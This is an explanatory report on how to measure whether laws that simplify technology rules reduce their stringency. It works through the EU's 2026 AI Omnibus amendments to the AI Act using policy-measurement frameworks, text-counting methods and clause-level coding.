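# How to measure whether simplifying technology rules lowers their safety stringency

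## What stringency is, and what a simplification law changes

Regulatory stringency is the degree to which a rule constrains the conduct it covers. Political scientists and economists measure it to compare countries or to track a field of law over time. Measuring it has become more important in practice as governments revise their technology rules in the name of simplification. In July 2026 the European Union amended its Artificial Intelligence Act with a regulation, the AI Omnibus, whose declared purpose was to make compliance easier while keeping the same level of protection. Supporters of such laws call them streamlining, and opponents call them rollbacks. Both labels imply a claim about stringency, which can be tested once it is clear what to measure.

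### Paper, practice and two kinds of cost

A rule's stringency on paper often differs from its stringency in practice. Stringency on paper is what the legal text requires, of whom and from what date. Stringency in practice is what firms face given the level of enforcement and the capacity of the authorities. A speed limit of 50 on a road without police or cameras is as stringent on paper as any other limit of 50, but less stringent in practice because drivers learn that it is not enforced.

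Complying with a rule also costs money in two ways, and most arguments about simplification depend on distinguishing them. Substantive compliance costs are the costs of changing the product or conduct itself, and administrative costs are the costs of reporting, recording and proving compliance. Suppose a food-safety rule requires restaurants to store meat below 5 °C and record the fridge's temperature twice a day. Buying and running a fridge that stays below 5 °C is a substantive compliance cost. The time spent filling in the logbook and showing it to an inspector is an administrative cost.

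Suppose the government revises the rule to accept readings from a cheap sensor in place of the handwritten log. The owner saves time, and the meat stays as cold as before. This is a simplification, which here means a change that reduces the time or money needed to comply, or to show compliance, and leaves protection the same. If the government instead raises the limit to 8 °C, the owner saves on electricity and customers face more risk. This is a rollback, a change that lowers the protection a rule gives, whatever the government calls it.

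Suppose a government keeps the temperature limit for meat but abolishes the log. The saving is purely administrative, and the duty to keep meat cold is unchanged. But the inspector comes once a year, and the log was the only evidence about the other days. An owner with a failing fridge is now less likely to be caught, and some owners will put off the repair. Cutting administrative costs can therefore reduce safety, so an assessment has to consider what each record was for.

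### Density and intensity

The most developed vocabulary for such changes comes from research on environmental policy. *Measuring environmental policy change* (Knill, Schulze and Tosun, 2011) splits change into two dimensions, density and intensity. Policy density is the number of rules and instruments in a field. It counts the things a government regulates, such as sulphur dioxide from coal plants, and the means it uses, such as a ban or a tax. Policy intensity is how strict the rules are, and it has two parts. The level is the setting of the instrument, such as the permitted amount of emissions. The scope is the range of cases and parties the rules cover, so it widens when a government lowers the size at which a plant must comply. Knill and colleagues divided scope further into personal, substantive and temporal scope, meaning whom a rule binds, in what matters and when.

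Density and intensity can move in opposite directions. A new law in a young field usually raises both, because there were no rules before it. In an established field, Knill and colleagues argued, a government may add some rules while loosening others, for example to compensate firms affected by a new law that an international treaty required. Counting rules is therefore a poor way to tell whether a law has lost force. The AI Omnibus inserted new articles into the AI Act and added prohibitions to the existing Article 5, but it softened duties elsewhere, so someone who only counted provisions could conclude that EU regulation of AI had grown.

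A second difficulty is that counting legal changes shows their direction but little about their size. In their own application, Knill and colleagues coded clean air law in 24 OECD countries from 1976 to 2003, across twenty regulatory targets and twelve types of instrument. They counted each introduction or tightening as one expansion and each abolition or loosening as one dismantling, and took the difference as the net change. They did not weight the changes by size because they saw no way to compare a change in a tax rate with a change in an emission limit. Lowering an emission limit by one per cent therefore counts the same as halving it.

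They also tested whether policy could be inferred from its results, without coding the laws. This did not work well, because they could not consistently link clean air policy to emission levels, which also depend on income, industry and many other factors. Harm statistics matter for judging whether a rule is good, but they are weak evidence of whether a legislature has loosened it.

Level and scope still describe only the text. Michael Bauer and Christoph Knill later grouped them as "substantial intensity" and added "formal intensity", the capacity to apply the rules, as Radaelli and Rangoni (2025) recount in *Regulation and its metrics*. Formal intensity includes administrative capacity, such as an agency with enough money and staff, and procedural capacity, such as a procedure that brings everyone affected into rulemaking. Bauer and Knill added it because a government can dismantle a policy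 without editing it, by cutting the money and staff of the office that supervises it. Radaelli and Rangoni concede that formal intensity is not always easy to assess, but think it may help with the gap between formal stringency and stringency in practice.

That gap can open without a budget cut. Hurka, Haag and Kaplaner found that the average EU legal document had 25 articles in the early 1990s and more than 75 in 2021. *Bureaucratic quality and the gap between implementation burden and administrative capacities* cites their count in arguing that more policies generally mean more work for the authorities in charge of them. If the number of rules triples while staff numbers stay the same, each rule gets less supervision.

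### Four ways to dismantle a policy

Bauer, Jordan and colleagues (2012), in *Dismantling Public Policy*, use "policy dismantling" for the cutting, reduction or complete removal of existing policies. The term is close to rollback but not identical, because a government that abolishes one of two duplicate reporting duties has dismantled policy without necessarily making anyone less safe.

Bauer and Knill sorted dismantling strategies by whether anyone has decided to dismantle and whether the politicians concerned want people to notice, as Gravey and Jordan describe in *Policy dismantling at EU level*.

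| | Politicians avoid attention | Politicians seek attention |
|---|---|---|
| **No decision to dismantle** | Dismantling by default | Symbolic action |
| **Decision to dismantle** | Arena shifting | Active dismantling |

Dismantling by default happens when a rule stays the same while conditions change. For example, each year of inflation lowers the real value of a maximum fine set in euros, without any minister having to act. In symbolic action, politicians announce cuts, relabel policies or commission reports, but leave the law in place. In arena shifting, they transfer a policy to another level of government or another body, perhaps with a different budget, and what happens to it next depends on the recipient. In active dismantling, they cut the policy openly and deliberately, and may want credit for it.

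These are harder to tell apart in real cases than in a table. An active attempt that fails leaves the law unchanged, just as a symbolic one does. Gravey and Jordan therefore treated the two as ends of a continuum and looked for concrete initiatives along it. A national government that commissions a report on EU red tape is at the symbolic end, and it moves towards the active end if it then builds a coalition to act on the report.

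The typology concerns motive and visibility, neither of which is needed to measure stringency. A delay leaves people without the protection for just as long whether lawmakers adopt it in good faith or cynically. But the analyst can use the typology to decide where to look. Comparing the old and new text of a law will catch active dismantling. It will miss dismantling by default, since there is no new text, and after an arena shift it will show a duty leaving one law but not what has arrived in the other.

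### A bookkeeping formula

These distinctions fit into one line:

**stringency in practice = coverage × level of duty × time in force × strength of enforcement**

The formula is this report's own device for keeping the accounts in order. It is not an established index, and its results are only as good as the estimates that go into it. It applies to one duty at a time:

- *Coverage* is the share of the risky conduct that the duty reaches, from 0 to 1.
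- *Level* is how much the duty demands compared with the baseline, the state of affairs against which one measures the change. The baseline level is 1, and a tightened duty can exceed it.
- *Time in force* is the share of a chosen period during which the duty applies.
- *Strength of enforcement* runs from 0 to 1 and expresses how far firms have to reckon with consequences if they ignore the duty.

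Coverage corresponds to personal and substantive scope in Knill and colleagues' framework, and time in force corresponds to temporal scope. Time is a separate factor because postponement is the largest single item in the AI Omnibus. Enforcement includes both formal intensity and an authority's use of its capacity. Density is not a factor because each additional duty gets its own line.

In the restaurant example, with invented numbers, the original rule would reach 80% of the meat at risk over five years, apply throughout, and have an enforcement strength of one half. Its stringency is 0.8 × 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.40. The government then exempts small cafés, which lowers coverage to 0.6, and starts the rule a year late, which lowers time in force to 0.8. Stringency is now 0.6 × 1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.24. It has fallen by 40% in practice, although the temperature limit is still 5 °C.

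Why multiply? With an average, a strong factor could make up for a missing one. A strict duty that covers everyone from the first day but that no one enforces would score 0.75, which is absurd. A product gives it zero, and does the same for a duty that covers nobody or never begins to apply. Multiplication has a practical advantage as well. Writing 0 for the baseline and 1 for the revised rule, the relative change is

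S₁/S₀ = (C₁/C₀) × (L₁/L₀) × (T₁/T₀) × (E₁/E₀),

and every factor that the revision leaves alone cancels out. One can say that halving coverage halves stringency without knowing how strong enforcement was to begin with. This helps a good deal, because enforcement is usually the hardest of the four to estimate.

The formula has weak points. Many firms obey rules that no inspector checks, out of habit or for fear of a customer's lawsuit, so enforcement in the wide sense is seldom zero. The factors also affect one another, and an estimate has to include these side effects. Abolishing the fridge log lowers enforcement even though it looks like a change to a duty, and a postponement may raise enforcement if the authorities use the extra time to hire people. A wholly new duty has a baseline of zero, so the ratio is undefined and only the difference can be used. Comparing that gain with a loss on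 another duty requires a judgement about how much each duty matters, which the formula does not provide.

### The EU AI Act in brief

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The European Commission's overview *AI Act* describes the Act's four levels of risk, from nine banned practices down to systems with minimal or no risk. The most extensive duties apply to high-risk AI systems, the second-highest level. Most of these duties bind the provider, the firm that develops a system and puts it on the market. Some bind the deployer, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes as the user. A company that sells software for sorting job applications is a provider, and an employer who uses it is a deployer.

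A system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. Annex III lists high-risk uses, among them exam scoring, recruitment, credit scoring and remote biometric identification. Annex I lists EU product laws, and a system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of one, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product.

The AI Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, alongside the product law. Most of them do not apply directly to products in Section B, such as aircraft. Lawmakers are instead to add corresponding requirements to each sector's own legislation "in due course", according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), the AI Omnibus. Until they do, part of the paper stringency for Section B rests on requirements that have not been written. The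 Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B and obliged the Commission to add AI requirements to the machinery rules, and these requirements must ensure a consistent level of protection. This has the form of an arena shift. Whether it lowers protection depends on equivalence, the claim that a replacement rule protects as well as the one it replaces.

The Act states its high-risk requirements in general terms, and firms look for the detail in harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If a provider follows one of these standards, the authorities presume that its system meets the corresponding legal requirement (a "presumption of conformity"). According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 with a deadline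 of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and the rest were still in development.

National authorities supervise most AI systems. The AI Office, a body within the Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models, the kind that underlie chatbots. The Omnibus extended the Office's remit to cover, with some exceptions, systems that a company builds on a model from its own corporate group, and AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. Under Recital 29, the Commission should give the Office adequate staff and money. These resources are part of formal intensity, but a legal text alone cannot settle whether the Office gets them.

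### The AI Omnibus

The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus on 19 November 2025, alongside the data omnibus, a companion proposal on data protection, data and cybersecurity rules. According to Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the Commission argued that compliance had become more burdensome than planned because standards and guidance were missing and member states were slow to designate their authorities. It estimated savings of up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. It carried out no separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments "technical in nature". Niestadt notes that some stakeholders did not accept this, and that Parliament had earlier urged the Commission to prepare impact assessments for all legislative proposals.

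Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026, less than six months after the proposal (Fazlioglu, *Rewriting the rules of AI*). Parliament adopted the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The Council gave its final approval at the end of June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The regulation is dated 8 July and appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. It took effect on 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*), six days before many of the high-risk duties would have begun to apply.

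The final text loosens some rules and tightens others. It postpones the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, gives small mid-caps (firms just above the EU's threshold for small and medium-sized enterprises) some of the relief that smaller firms already had, and weakens the duty to train staff in AI literacy. It also bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

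Recital 2 gives the law's aim as meeting stakeholders' requests for measures that ease and clarify compliance "without reducing the level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights". On the day of the vote, the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) made a similar promise that the changes would help companies comply while the main provisions and the risk-based approach stayed. The law serves a wider Commission target to cut administrative burden by at least 25% for all firms, and by at least 35% for small and medium-sized ones, by 2029. Recital 2 sets no number or date for maintaining the level of protection.

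It is also unclear which baseline the promise refers to. Recital 2 refers to the protection that the AI Act's provisions "seek to achieve", which is stringency on paper. Recital 40 instead justifies the postponement by what would have happened in practice. The lawmakers argued that, with standards late and national authorities not yet in place, the duties could not have taken effect properly on 2 August 2026, and that keeping the date would have raised costs without good reason. Measured against the Act as written in 2024, the delay reduces the time the duties are in force. Measured against what would have happened in August 2026, with hardly any standards and few working authorities, the loss is smaller, and its size is an empirical question. Either baseline is defensible, but it is inconsistent to promise unchanged protection on paper and then defend the delay by what would have happened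 in practice.

Critics have attacked the law from both directions. According to Niestadt's summary, the European consumer organisation BEUC objected that the original proposals went far beyond targeted changes. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act overregulates and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and only buy time. If Raposo is right, the law mostly changes one factor, time in force, and firms will face much the same duties when the new dates arrive.

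## The wording of duties: counting and coding legal text

The level of a duty is the one of the four factors in the bookkeeping formula that depends most directly on wording. A legislature can reduce what a rule requires by changing one verb, even if the rule's scope, dates and inspectors stay the same. Analysts look for such changes with methods that range from counting pages, which a computer can do for a country's entire law, to analyzing each clause by hand.

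### Counting pages and binding words

According to Jones and McLaughlin's *Measurement Options for Regulatory Budgeting* (2022), US federal regulation grew from about 10,000 pages in 1950 to 185,984 in 2019. Economists have used such page counts as a rough measure of how much a state regulates. Jones and McLaughlin consider them particularly crude, partly because a new font or page size changes the total. Radaelli and Rangoni object that a single page, or one number in a sentence, can contain a strict prohibition. Page counts also rise when a legislature adds exemptions.

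RegData, begun in 2012, counts binding words instead. It searches the Code of Federal Regulations, the collected rules of US federal agencies, for five terms that usually create an obligation or a ban: "shall", "must", "may not", "required" and "prohibited". *RegData U.S. 5.0 User's Guide* (McLaughlin, Gilbert and colleagues, 2023) calls each occurrence a restriction and gives totals for every year from 1970 to 2022. A newer version also counts obligations inside lists, where one "must" may apply to ten separate items. RegData estimates the number of restrictions on a single industry by multiplying the restrictions in each part of the code by the probability that the part concerns that industry, then adding up the results.

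Two people who run the program on the same text get the same number, counting takes little effort, and the total gives a baseline for judging any change. The federal code, for example, contained 841,978 restrictions in 1999 and 853,667 in 2000, a rise of 1.39%. Jones and McLaughlin, who is one of RegData's creators, therefore recommend text counts to governments that want to cap the total volume of their rules.

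The count is much less reliable for judging whether a particular revision loosened the law. In 2022 the federal total fell by 5,606, one of only six annual falls in the series. McLaughlin and colleagues traced the fall to two actions by the Environmental Protection Agency that together removed 9,678 restrictions from the code, a drop partly offset by additions elsewhere. The agency had moved rules into outside documents that the code incorporates by reference, and firms still have to follow those documents. The AI Omnibus similarly moves machinery to a different law, so a count of the AI Act alone would fall whether or not the machinery rules make up for the loss.

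Many obligations never appear in formal law. When the Canadian province of Manitoba counted its requirements by hand, it found 80% of them in policies, forms and guidance, 15% in regulations and only 5% in statutes. Manitoba also counted frequency, so an item on a form due four times a year scored four, rather than the one it would score in British Columbia's older count. RegData's software would miss a change from quarterly to annual reporting because it counts binding words, which would stay the same.

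A word count also ignores how important each rule is. A Cato Institute research brief, based on a 2020 paper by Calomiris, Mamaysky and Yang, compared two measures for the first year of the Trump administration. The volume of regulatory words grew at the average rate of the Obama years, while the number of new rules with high estimated costs fell steeply. Calomiris and colleagues suspected that staff employed to write rules keep writing at the same pace, however important the rules are. They instead counted discussion of regulation in companies' quarterly calls with investors, reasoning that people spend scarce time only on what matters. This measure weights rules by their importance to shareholders, which may have little to do with how much the rules protect anyone.

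Amending laws raise a further problem, because a binding word can loosen a rule. In the AI Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council added a sentence under which systems used solely for purposes such as convenience "shall not qualify as safety components". RegData's software would count that as one more restriction, although the sentence keeps those systems out of the high-risk class. The paragraph that narrows the new ban on sexual deepfakes uses "only prohibited where" twice, and the software would count each use as a restriction too.

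QuantGov, the platform behind RegData, offers a companion dataset that counts deregulatory words in final rules, such as "delay", "eliminate" and "repeal". Counting these words would not help here. A search for "delay" in the Omnibus finds "without undue delay" in provisions requiring authorities to act quickly, while the Omnibus postpones the high-risk duties by setting new dates.

### Taking a clause apart

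Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom introduced the Institutional Grammar in 1995 as a way to compare rules of any kind by their parts. They split a statement into up to five components, known by the initials ADICO:

- *Attributes*: whom the statement applies to.
- *Deontic*: the word that permits, obliges or forbids, such as "may", "must" or "must not".
- *aIm*: the action or outcome concerned.
- *Conditions*: when and where it applies.
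- *Or else*: the consequence of disobeying.

With a fine added, the restaurant rule from the previous section reads: owners (attributes) must (deontic) record the fridge's temperature (aim) twice a day (conditions) or pay €200 (or else). Crawford and Ostrom call a statement with all five parts a rule. Without the "or else" it is a norm, and without the deontic too it is a shared strategy, something people do because it suits them. If a government drops the fine and keeps the sentence, a word count stays the same, but under the grammar the rule has become a norm.

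Christopher Frantz and Saba Siddiki later refined the scheme as IG 2.0. They separated regulative statements, which tell someone what to do, from constitutive ones, which define what something is. "Shall not qualify as safety components" is constitutive, so a coder using IG 2.0 would not mistake it for a duty. The software *IG Parser* (2025) lets coders mark up a text in a fixed notation and trace each coded item back to the original words, which helps when two coders disagree.

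Laws rarely put all five components in one sentence. The penalty is often dozens of articles away from the duty, and a coder who reads only the duty will record a norm where the law contains a rule. The grammar can show that a legislature replaced one aim with another, but it doesn't rank them, so someone still has to judge which aim demands more.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

Kenneth Abbott and colleagues (2000) proposed three scales of "legalisation" to describe international agreements, many of which no court enforces. Together, the scales place an arrangement somewhere between soft and hard law.

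Obligation is how strongly a text binds. Unconditional duties rank highest, such as the article of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations that makes a mission's archives inviolable. Duties with escape clauses or national reservations rank next, followed by duties merely to "endeavour" to do something, then recommendations, and finally texts that expressly deny any legal force. Precision ranges from rules that leave only narrow questions of interpretation, through broad standards that get their meaning when someone applies them to a case, to phrases so vague that nobody could tell whether a party had complied. Delegation is the authority third parties have to settle disputes and to make and implement further rules. It ranges from diplomacy among the parties to courts with binding jurisdiction and bureaucracies that can issue binding regulations.

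The obligation scale is useful for simplification laws because legislators swap words like "ensure", "endeavour to" and "consider" for one another. Precision needs more careful interpretation, because a limit of 8 °C for meat is as precise as a limit of 5 °C but less strict. A precise rule may be easier to enforce, but it can also let firms see exactly how little they need to do.

Radaelli and Rangoni report that scholars using the scales have also disagreed about the same institutions, classing the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade and the International Court of Justice as more or less legalised depending on how they weighted and measured the dimensions. Bélanger and Fontaine-Skronski proposed treating obligation as a necessary condition, so that detail and delegation cannot make up for a text that binds nobody. The bookkeeping formula multiplies its factors for much the same reason.

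Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) apply a related precaution to AI policy in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*. They score the policies of seven countries and the EU on ordered scales, tie each score to the provision that supports it, and treat legal force separately from detail. A voluntary framework can explain a practice in far more detail than a statute and still carry no penalty for a company that ignores it.

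### Three frameworks on one case

Radaelli and Rangoni compared the Institutional Grammar, legalisation, and density and intensity by applying all three to the EU's rules on credit rating agencies, the firms that grade how likely borrowers are to repay. Before the financial crisis, these agencies followed a voluntary code that the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) issued in 2004. In 2009 the EU adopted a binding regulation, which it amended in 2011 and 2013.

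Using the grammar, Radaelli and Rangoni found that "should" had become "shall", that vague conditions such as "when appropriate" had become fixed ones such as "annually", and that fines and loss of registration had been added as the missing "or else". They concluded that norms had turned into rules. They also sorted the provisions into Ostrom's seven types of rule, which cover matters such as who may enter a market, who decides, and what information people must disclose. This produced many detailed findings, for instance that compulsory registration had replaced free entry, but no single clear conclusion.

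On the legalisation scales, the rules had moved from soft law to hard law. Obligation and precision rose, and delegation rose most visibly, because the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) gained the power to supervise the agencies and to propose binding technical standards. Only this framework showed who settles disputes. The EU's Court of Justice can annul, reduce or increase the penalties that ESMA imposes.

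Policy expanded in both density and intensity. The 2013 amendment extended the rules to ratings of government debt and required some clients to change agency periodically. ESMA, with more than 350 staff in 2024, also had far more capacity than IOSCO's small secretariat. The instruments were hard to count because Radaelli and Rangoni could not say whether new provisions on corporate governance were a separate instrument or part of the existing rules on conflicts of interest. The number of instruments increased either way, but the size of the increase depends on the answer.

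The three frameworks agreed, which is reassuring but not surprising, because Radaelli and Rangoni deliberately chose an extreme case. Almost any measure would register a move from a voluntary code to licences and fines. The case therefore offers little evidence on whether the frameworks can detect a small loosening inside a law that stays binding, which is what simplification laws usually raise. All three frameworks also start from the written rules, and only density and intensity covers the capacity to apply them, through its formal side.

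### Language models as coders

Coding by hand is slow, so researchers have begun to use language models for part of the work. The models' accuracy depends heavily on how much interpretation the task requires.

The most impressive figures come from simple material. Haman (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, tested 59 models on the interpretive coding of posts. The best low-cost models matched the reference labels in roughly 97–99% of cases and could code 50,000 posts for a few dollars. But the reference labels came from three stronger models, and Haman checked them and kept only those on which all three agreed. The match rate therefore measures agreement with other models on items where the stronger models already agreed, and it probably overstates how well models would code contested legal clauses.

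Tests of language models on legal material are more relevant here. *The Law of Stop* (2026) cites a 2024 article by Choi that found GPT-4 about as good as human coders in empirical legal research. *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models for Deductive Qualitative Coding* (2025) tested several ChatGPT models on sorting summaries of legal cases by topic, and their reliability scores came close to the usual threshold for "substantial" agreement. Without careful steering, the models tended to choose the broadest category, "Law and Crime". Some of the disagreements do not look like errors by the model. For example, human coders had filed most labour disputes in the entertainment industry under "Culture", while the model tended to choose "Labor", which seems at least as sensible.

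Coders agree less as questions become more interpretive, whoever does the coding. In *The Law of Stop*, two coders chose the same value for 91% of incidents on a preliminary screen, 80% on the type of stop mechanism, and 60% on feasibility. Coding a duty's strictness is more like coding feasibility than coding its topic, because deciding whether "support" demands less than "ensure" means judging what a firm could get away with.

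Raw agreement also flatters coders when most answers are the same, as they would be for an amending law that leaves most clauses alone. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement one would expect by chance. Suppose two coders each mark 90% of clauses "unchanged". By chance alone they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. If they actually agree on 91%, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, which is middling. *The Law of Stop* warns that kappa can be too severe in such cases, so a study should publish both numbers. More useful still is the agreement on the clauses that at least one coder marked as changed.

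Researchers who use models to code AI law mostly keep people in charge. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes a dataset of 587 legal provisions, of which models helped to extract 471. Each of those 471 records has a confidence flag. Two researchers had to validate any record flagged as low-confidence, and an expert's reading overrode the model's. The team revised its codebook through fourteen major versions as new questions came up in the texts. *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (2026) tested whether models turn legislation into working decision rules more reliably when someone first labels the actors, actions, objects and recipients. These labels are close to the grammar's components.

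None of these figures measures accuracy on strictness, and high accuracy on topics does not imply it. It is safer to have a model and two lawyers each fill in the grammar's slots for the old and new clauses, without telling them which is which. The lawyers then judge only the slots that differ, and readers can check their reasons. The worked example below follows that order, but it comes from a single reading and nobody has tested it against other coders.

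### Article 4: from ensuring to supporting

The AI literacy duty had applied since February 2025 when the Omnibus changed it. The Austrian regulator RTR had explained that the original duty covered all AI systems and models, whatever their level of risk. The first row of the table codes the 2024 text, and the other rows code its replacement.

| Clause | Who | Binding word | Aim | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
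| Old Article 4 | Providers and deployers | shall | Take measures to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among staff and others who operate AI for them | "To their best extent"; considering staff's knowledge, the context and the people affected |
| New 4(1), first sentence | Providers and deployers | shall | Take measures to support the development of that literacy | The same considerations, without "to their best extent" |
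| New 4(1), second sentence | Providers and deployers | none | Need not guarantee any specific level in any individual | None |
| New 4(2), first sentence | Commission and member states | shall | Support and facilitate firms' efforts | Especially those of small and medium-sized firms |
| New 4(2), second sentence | Commission | shall | Publish practical examples of how to comply | On the Act's information platform |
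| New 4(3) | European AI Board | shall | Adopt recommendations, including common objectives | Considering European competence frameworks |

The crude measures all suggest that the article became stricter. It grows from 77 words to 185, and "shall" appears four times instead of once. The count of terms on RegData's full list rises from one to five, because the last paragraph also refers to literacy "required under paragraph 1". But three of the four uses of "shall" bind public bodies. Firms still have one duty, though the coding shows that its aim has changed.

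The article's scores on the legalisation scales move in different directions. Obligation falls because "take measures to support" is closer to "endeavour" than "ensure a sufficient level" was, although the firm's duty still binds. Precision rises a little because the text now states one thing that firms need not do and the Commission will publish examples. Delegation also rises, in the weak form of recommendations. An analyst who added the three scores could report that the article had become harder law.

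The grammar's fifth component, "or else", has no column because neither version of Article 4 names a penalty. The 2024 Act leaves penalties largely to the member states, and Article 99(4), which lists the provisions that carry standard fines, omits Article 4. For systems that the AI Office supervises, the Omnibus added Article 75c, which extends those fines to infringements of any applicable provision, even if Article 99(4) does not list it. On its wording, this includes Article 4, so a large company that builds services on its own model may now face a weaker duty with a firmer sanction. Other employers do not face this added sanction.

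Defenders of the change can argue that it did not weaken the duty on firms in substance. The old duty already required only best efforts, and it did not define "sufficient" in a way that a firm could test itself against. A cautious employer might have paid to examine every employee and file the results without anyone learning anything. The new second sentence removes that worry, and the new first sentence drops the excuse "to their best extent". A firm that does nothing is in breach under both versions. If the public bodies do their part, employees may end up better trained than they would have been under a vague duty.

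On the other side, the old duty set a target, "a sufficient level", while "to their best extent" qualified how hard a firm had to try to reach it. The new text contains no target. The European Commission's *Article 4* page summarised the old duty for the public as one to ensure a sufficient level, leaving out the best-efforts qualifier. The lawmakers' reasons also suggest a reduction. They wrote in recital 8 that "stringent obligations" to ensure a sufficient level would not suit every type of provider and deployer, and add to the compliance burden, particularly for smaller firms. If the new duty burdens firms less, it presumably requires less of them, unless the whole reduction comes from less paperwork and legal doubt.

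Suppose three employers use software to rank job applicants. The first offers no training and breaches both versions of the duty. The second trains its recruiters until they can recognise an unreliable ranking, and complies with both. The third shows everyone a general video about AI, but its recruiters still accept every ranking without question, and here the two versions give different results. Under the old text, an authority could object that the recruiters' level of AI literacy was insufficient and that the employer could have done more. Under the new text, the employer has a good defence because the video is a measure that supports the development of AI literacy.

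So the level of the firm's duty fell, while its coverage stayed the same. How far it fell depends on how many employers resemble the third. Finding that number would require evidence beyond the legal text, such as a survey testing recruiters' understanding before and after July 2026.

### Article 72(3): from a binding template to guidance

Providers of high-risk systems must collect and review experience from the systems' use after sale so that they can correct faults. They base this work on a post-market monitoring plan. Under the old Article 72(3), which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72* reproduces, the Commission had to adopt a binding implementing act by 2 February 2026, with a template for the plan and a list of the elements that providers had to include. The Omnibus replaced the act with guidance, "including a template", which the Commission must issue by 2 September 2027. The word "voluntary"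 appears only in recital 41.

The paragraph's word count moves the opposite way from Article 4's, falling from 79 to 54, and "shall" appears three times instead of four. Yet both duties on the provider keep their exact wording. The monitoring system must still be based on a plan, and the plan must still form part of the technical documentation. The change removes a power to add binding detail to those duties. On Abbott and colleagues' scales, delegation falls, and the detailed content of a plan moves from obligation to recommendation. Precision could rise or fall, since free-standing guidance can be longer and more concrete than a legal act.

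The argument that this change loses nothing rests on the duties that remain. The lawmakers argued in recital 41 that providers would be freer to fit monitoring to their own organisation, and that guidance would still make clear what the law expects. A uniform form does not itself make a system safer, and a binding list can even lead providers to fill in each heading and look no further. On this view the change is a simplification in the strict sense, because it lowers the cost of showing compliance and leaves the monitoring intact.

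With the list, however, authorities would have known what to look for. If a binding list had required a procedure for collecting user complaints, for example, a plan without one would have been unlawful for that reason alone. With a voluntary template, the authority has to argue from the general monitoring duty that the omission makes the plan inadequate, and the provider can reply that its own approach suits its organisation better. Plans in different formats are also harder to compare across providers. Member states lose a vote too, because a committee of their representatives would have had to approve the implementing act. The Commission must still take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion on the guidance.

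Preparation time also shrinks. The old template was due six months before the duties for Annex III systems were to begin, and the new one is due three months before the duties' new starting date of 2 December 2027.

Compared with the 2024 text, this slightly lowers the level of the duty, by an amount that depends on what the binding list would have contained. Market surveillance authorities could test the lawmakers' view in 2028 by sampling monitoring plans and counting how many lack an element of the voluntary template without a good reason. If few do, the binding version would have added little beyond paperwork.

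## Scope: who and what is still covered

A legislature can leave every duty in a law as it was and still weaken the law by applying it to fewer cases. A change that takes persons, products or uses out of a rule's scope is a carve-out. Comparing the wording of duties, as with Article 4, will not reveal one, because the firms that remain covered have the same duties as before. The measure for this is the coverage ratio:

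coverage ratio = cases covered under the new rule / cases covered under the old rule

The scope term in the bookkeeping formula is C₁/C₀. A ratio of 1 means no cases have dropped out, and 0.7 means the rule has lost 30% of its cases. The ratio exceeds 1 if the legislature extends an existing duty to new cases.

The coverage ratio divides the number of systems the new rule covers by the number the old rule would cover, and both counts have to describe the same population at the same moment. Suppose a law covers 1,000 systems, a carve-out removes 30% of them, and the market then doubles. The law now covers 1,400 systems, more than it did before the carve-out. But the old rule would have covered 2,000, so the coverage ratio is 0.7.

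### Firms, products or people

The ratio also depends on what one counts. Suppose a law covers 100 companies that sell software for screening job applicants. Their 400 products process 10 million applications a year. One possible revision exempts the 60 small companies, whose 120 products process half a million of those applications. Another exempts tools that "merely sort" applications. Only five products qualify, but they process 6 million applications. Two large companies make these products, and both also sell other software that the law still covers.

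| What one counts | Covered before | After exempting small companies | After exempting sorting tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 100 | 40 (ratio 0.40) | 100 (ratio 1.00) |
| Products | 400 | 280 (ratio 0.70) | 395 (ratio 0.99) |
| Applications a year | 10 million | 9.5 million (ratio 0.95) | 4 million (ratio 0.40) |

The exemption for small companies covers a large share of companies but a very small share of applications, and the reverse is true of the exemption for sorting tools. Company counts are useful for estimating how many firms save money. The number of people exposed is a better measure of protection, since they bear the harm. However, this count gives equal weight to someone whose application a program misplaces and someone who works next to a robot arm, so an analyst can report life-threatening uses separately.

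### The missing denominator

Nobody knows how many AI systems the AI Act's high-risk rules originally covered, which is the denominator needed to calculate the share still covered. Providers classify their own systems, and many had not yet had to do so because the high-risk duties had not begun when the AI Omnibus changed them. The Act's public database is meant to list Annex III systems, but providers do not have to register AI built into Annex I products. Even a complete register would leave open what counts as one system. A hiring tool that a company sells in five versions to 3,000 employers could count as one system, as five or as 3,000.

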